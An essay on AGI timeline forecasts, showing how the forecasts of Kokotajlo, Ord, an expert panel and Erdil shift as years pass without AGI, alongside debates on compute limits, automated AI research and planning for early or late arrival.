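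In the formula, this reply means multiplying by the chance that anyone is alive. That chance is also the denominator, so it cancels and leaves $S_i(t)$, the ordinary survival probability. Defenders of the shadow have to explain why a forecaster should take their own survival for granted before comparing the hypotheses. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but this matters little here unless AGI is very likely to kill everyone.

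The shadow also leaves most of the evidence from progress visible. Living people can see which benchmarks AI has mastered and which research papers it has failed to write, and can ask how likely those results were under each hypothesis. Someone who fully accepted the argument and ignored all 70 years without AGI would still have to account for FrontierMath and the two rejected papers.

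## What do current forecasts imply if AGI does not come soon?

A published AGI forecast usually gives a median date and perhaps a few percentages. If AGI hasn't come by 2029 or 2033 and the forecaster has learned nothing else, they should divide the probability they originally gave each later period by the probability they gave to no AGI by that year.

### Kokotajlo's forecast, term by term

In early 2026 Ord described Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI would be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Kokotajlo put the chance that this happens during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, at 28%, with 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for later.

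The 13% looks small, but anyone who reaches January 2033 without AGI has only 37% of the original probability left to share out. The chances for the three terms, each given no arrival before it, are

$$\frac{28}{100}=28\%, \qquad \frac{35}{72}\approx 49\%, \qquad \frac{13}{37}\approx 35\%$$

The current term had about three years left, so 28% is roughly 10% a year. The rates for the next two terms are about 15% and 10% a year. Kokotajlo also gave a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25 years, so we can add one more row if we assume a steady rate between 2037 and 2051.

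| No AGI by | Chance in the following term | Chance per year | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 28% | 10% | 2030 |
| January 2029 | 49% | 15% | early 2033 |
| January 2033 | 35% | 10% | about 2041 |
| January 2037 | 22% | 6% | about 2048 |

On these figures, Kokotajlo could say AGI is "about four years away" in 2026 and, if it hasn't arrived, say the same in 2029 without changing his mind. The median wait stays the same because the yearly chance of AGI rises between those dates. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2033, the median wait doubles to eight years.

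Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five years, and would miss that the forecast ranges from next year to six presidential terms away.

Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved much earlier, as the November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues showed. Later that month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50% that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029. That averages about 30% a year for two years, three times the rate in the first row of the table.

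### Ord's forecast and the expert panel

Ord's forecast is for transformative AI, loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance of it arriving within five years, and his median is 2038. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years, with 10% on earlier dates and 10% on later ones.

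The next table compares this with the expert forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026. The panel's figures already account for the 20% chance it gives to no AGI before 2100.

| Forecast | Period | Chance of arrival by the end | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2026 to 2029 | 10% | 3.5% |
| | 2029 to 2031 | 20% | 5.7% |
| | 2031 to 2038 | 50% | 6.5% |
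| | 2038 to 2126 | 90% | 1.8% |
| Expert panel | 2026 to 2039 | 20% | 1.6% |
| | 2040 to 2050 | 40% | 2.6% |
| | 2051 to 2065 | 60% | 2.7% |
| | 2066 to 2099 | 80% | 2.0% |

Both forecasts have the same shape as Kokotajlo's, stretched over a longer time. The 1.8% in Ord's last row is an average over 88 years, and the yearly chance probably declines steadily over that period. If the yearly chance after 2038 falls in inverse proportion to the time since 2026, it starts at about 6% and reaches 1.5% in 2076. On that assumption, five years without transformative AI would move Ord's median from 2038 to about 2042, and reaching 2038 without it would move the median to about 2056.

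The panel's experts start with an 80% chance that AGI comes this century. If it has not come by the end of 2039, that chance falls to 75%. It falls to 67% if AGI has not come by the end of 2050, and to 50% if it has not come by the end of 2065. At each of these dates, the chance that it comes in the following year is no lower than at the start. Superforecasters also start at 80%, but their median year is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

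The panel's rates are far below Kokotajlo's partly because the question it answered also required a majority of panelists to agree that AGI exists. The panel's answers are also becoming outdated. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model came close to the time horizon that the median expert expected for the end of 2026.

AI could change the world enormously even if AGI comes late. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as agriculture did, and a further 11% chance that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. Together that is 35%, compared with about 20% for AGI by the end of 2039. The comparison is rough because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, but it suggests that some experts expect such changes from AI that falls short of the panel's definition of AGI.

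### "This decade or bust"

Some forecasters have argued that the yearly chance of AGI must drop after about 2030 because growth in computing power will slow, regardless of whether beliefs about AGI's difficulty change. Patel (2025) summarized this as "It's either this decade or bust", then softened "bust" to a lower chance per year. Developers had been increasing the computing power used to train the best systems more than fourfold a year. They can't keep that up past 2030, because they would run short of chips and electricity, and training would eventually require too large a share of the world's income. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy improvements.

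Todd made a similar case in 2025. He attributed recent progress to more computing power and better algorithms, and he expected growth in both to run into limits around 2030.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. That left half the probability for after 2032, when the yearly chance was supposed to be low. If it were 3%, for example, the median wait from 2032 would be 23 years. Patel accepted that if AI had not reached this point by 2032, the world might look fairly normal into the 2040s.

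This fall in the yearly chance of AGI comes from slower growth in inputs, so even a forecaster who knew exactly how hard AGI is would predict the fall. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power has a 10% chance of producing AGI. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months and the yearly chance is about 6%. If growth slows to 50% a year, a tenfold increase takes almost six years and the yearly chance is under 2%.

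A forecaster who doesn't know how hard AGI is will also update as years pass without it. Suppose the chance of AGI per tenfold increase is 20% under an easy hypothesis and 2% under a hard one, and both hypotheses have equal weight at the end of 2026. Suppose also that growth is fourfold a year until the end of 2030.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Growth stays at fourfold | Growth slows to 50% |
|---|---|---|
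| With the weights of 2026 | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| After four years without AGI | 5.5% | 1.7% |

The slowdown divides the yearly chance by about 3.3, and updating divides it by about 1.25. Together they divide it by four. (The figures are only for illustration, and a wider gap between the hypotheses would make updating matter more.)

If investors funded a return to fast growth in 2035, the yearly chance of AGI would jump back up, but the easy hypothesis would not regain the weight it had lost. Slow growth also makes each year without AGI less informative. In this example, each such year after the slowdown shifts the odds between easy and hard only as much as three and a half months did before it. Someone who treated each year of the 2030s as being as informative as a year before the slowdown would come to overestimate how hard AGI is.

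### Can progress continue without larger training runs?

The argument is weaker if AI can keep improving without much more computing power. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) recorded how well Anthropic's models predict text after their first stage of training. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this total includes the later stages of training.

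If training compute had grown fourfold each year since GPT-3, it would have reached about $10^{27}$ operations by 2026. Some of that year's leading models used less than a tenth of that amount. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. He also said that computing power remains important for that research.

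Greenblatt made a related point in 2025, in reply to Patel. A human brain performs perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and training runs would soon use thousands of times as many. If AI could learn from experience as efficiently as people do, today's computers would be enough. On this view the bottleneck is a missing idea, which could arrive after 2030 as well as before.

Nobody knows how fast algorithms are improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how much less computing power developers need each year to get the same result, and the error bars run from a factor of 1.1 to 300. A slowdown in the growth of computing power would hardly matter if the true factor were near the top of that range, but algorithms could not make up for it if the factor were near the bottom.

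Gains from better algorithms may also depend on larger computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that saves about 10% of the computing power in a small training run but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. If computing power stopped growing, gains of that kind would stop too, and past measurements would overstate what algorithms can do alone. Davidson thinks the overstatement is small, because AI companies probably measure progress over a few months at a time, during which the size of their runs changes little. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

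### AI that speeds up AI research

In a reply to Patel, Kokotajlo objected to the 2025 argument on different grounds. He predicted that once AI could outperform the best programmers, algorithms would improve much faster. He expected ideas that intuitively seemed to belong to 2032 to arrive within the same year, before any limit on computing power could slow progress.

Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, was still "moderately bearish in the short term". By November 2026, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said this would take "at least the better part of a decade".

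Some of the evidence comes from inside the companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic weighed heavily, as did Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage went from about \$1,000 a day of AI coding work to more than \$7,000 over one summer.

The rest of Patel's argument draws on mathematics, where AI has succeeded without showing much ability to pose deep questions or open new fields. That is a serious gap for mathematicians, who want understanding as well as proofs. Patel argues that it matters much less in AI research, because companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models better, and they can measure that. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields may then be enough to make progress. Kirgis and colleagues' test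 provides some evidence against this, since the agents behind the two AI-written papers that reviewers rejected failed through poor judgement about what to pursue.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful in ordinary jobs. What has changed is how soon Patel expects automated research to fix this. The "or bust" half of the slogan still applies, because the yearly chance of AGI would still fall in the 2030s if automated research disappoints and computing power stops growing quickly.

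How far could AI researchers compensate for a shortage of computing power? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computing power})^{0.45}$$

If labour and computing power both double, so does the speed of progress. If computing power is fixed, labour has to grow about 3.5 times to double it. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. By this argument, AI itself caused less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. In that case, automated research could still overcome the limits of the 2030s, but it would need far more AI labour than Anthropic's recent pace suggests.

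### Erdil's longer timelines

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long been one of the better-known defenders of late AGI dates. In 2025, an interview with Patel opened with a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", and Erdil's median date for the automation of all remote work was 2045. Patel reports that in late November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what Erdil calls the software-only singularity. In that scenario, the stock of computers stays fixed and the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI uses both more efficiently to build still better AI, and this cycle continues long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for high confidence and gives this scenario a 10–20% chance within three years.

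Even a 20% chance before 2029 is about 10% a year. If full automation counts as the same event, reaching 50% by the end of 2040 takes only about 4% a year after that. Erdil's forecast therefore includes a version of "this decade or bust", in which the fast route either works fairly soon or looks much less likely. The two events are not quite the same, so the size of the drop in the yearly chance is uncertain.

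Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is at the other end of the range. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government arrives within a year if nobody slows down. This is already a yearly chance, so it needs no conversion.

Ord suggests that simply mixing the forecasts of several experts is a reasonable approach. Each year without AGI then shifts weight between experts, as it does between hypotheses. Suppose someone in late 2026 trusts Kokotajlo and Erdil equally, and reads Kokotajlo as giving a 50% chance, and Erdil a 20% chance, that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. The weight on Kokotajlo's forecast should fall from 50% to 38% if no such AI has arrived by the start of 2029, and rise to 71% if it has.

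Two more years without AGI would not discredit Kokotajlo, although many people will probably say that it does. Impressive new abilities would not necessarily count against Erdil either, because he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord argues that it is a common mistake to treat forecasts this wide as a licence to choose a favourite date. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't, just because experts say that no eruption is also credible. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it may not clear until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses are left.

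He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have moved from hedging against early arrival to betting on it. If transformative AI comes in 2035, they will face a different US president and perhaps different leading companies, a stronger Chinese chip industry and a public that has lived through heavy job losses. Plans built around the politics of 2026 could be useless by then. People who warned of AI risk may also have lost credibility, particularly if the public remembers *AI 2027* as a failed prediction rather than the illustration it was meant to be.

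A late arrival also leaves time for slow projects such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. On his forecast, there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It would keep 92% on the panel's rates and 52% on Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast. Even on Kokotajlo's forecast, a slow project is worth choosing if it would do about twice as much good as a quick one. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

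Greenblatt agrees with much of this but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. In reply to Ord, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. That is about 11% a year for the first two and a half years and 15% a year for the next two and a half. Greenblatt also argued that work achieves more if AGI comes early, because fewer people are working on the problem now, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. Most work aimed at early arrival would still be useful if AGI came late, whereas work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AGI comes early.

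Suppose one project helps only if AGI comes within five years and another only if it comes later. At Ord's 20% chance of AGI within five years, the early project is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good in its own scenario as the late project would in its own. At Greenblatt's 50%, any advantage is enough. If the early project would instead keep half the late project's value when AGI comes later, as Greenblatt's point about transfer suggests, Ord's threshold drops from four to two. So someone could accept Ord's dates and still side with Greenblatt if they think early work transfers this well and has more than twice the leverage. The objection Greenblatt takes most seriously is that work on making the future better, as opposed to avoiding disaster, may have more leverage if AGI comes late.

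Other readers disputed how people are hedging now. One agreed with Ord about wide forecasts but thought that much research on problems other than alignment (giving AI the right aims) rests on an unstated assumption that decades remain, with no thought given to what to do if they don't. Another challenged Greenblatt's claim that planning for early arrival rarely does harm, because AI companies use the same reasoning to justify racing ahead. Mowshowitz would reject any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan with no fallback if the decisive events come later.

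The balance between quick and slow projects should shift the longer AGI takes to arrive. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, if AGI has not arrived by January 2029, a five-year project begun then would have a 46% chance of finishing before it does, slightly lower than for one begun in 2026. The chance then rises to 61% for a project begun in January 2033 and 73% for one begun in January 2037, again if AGI has not arrived by those dates.
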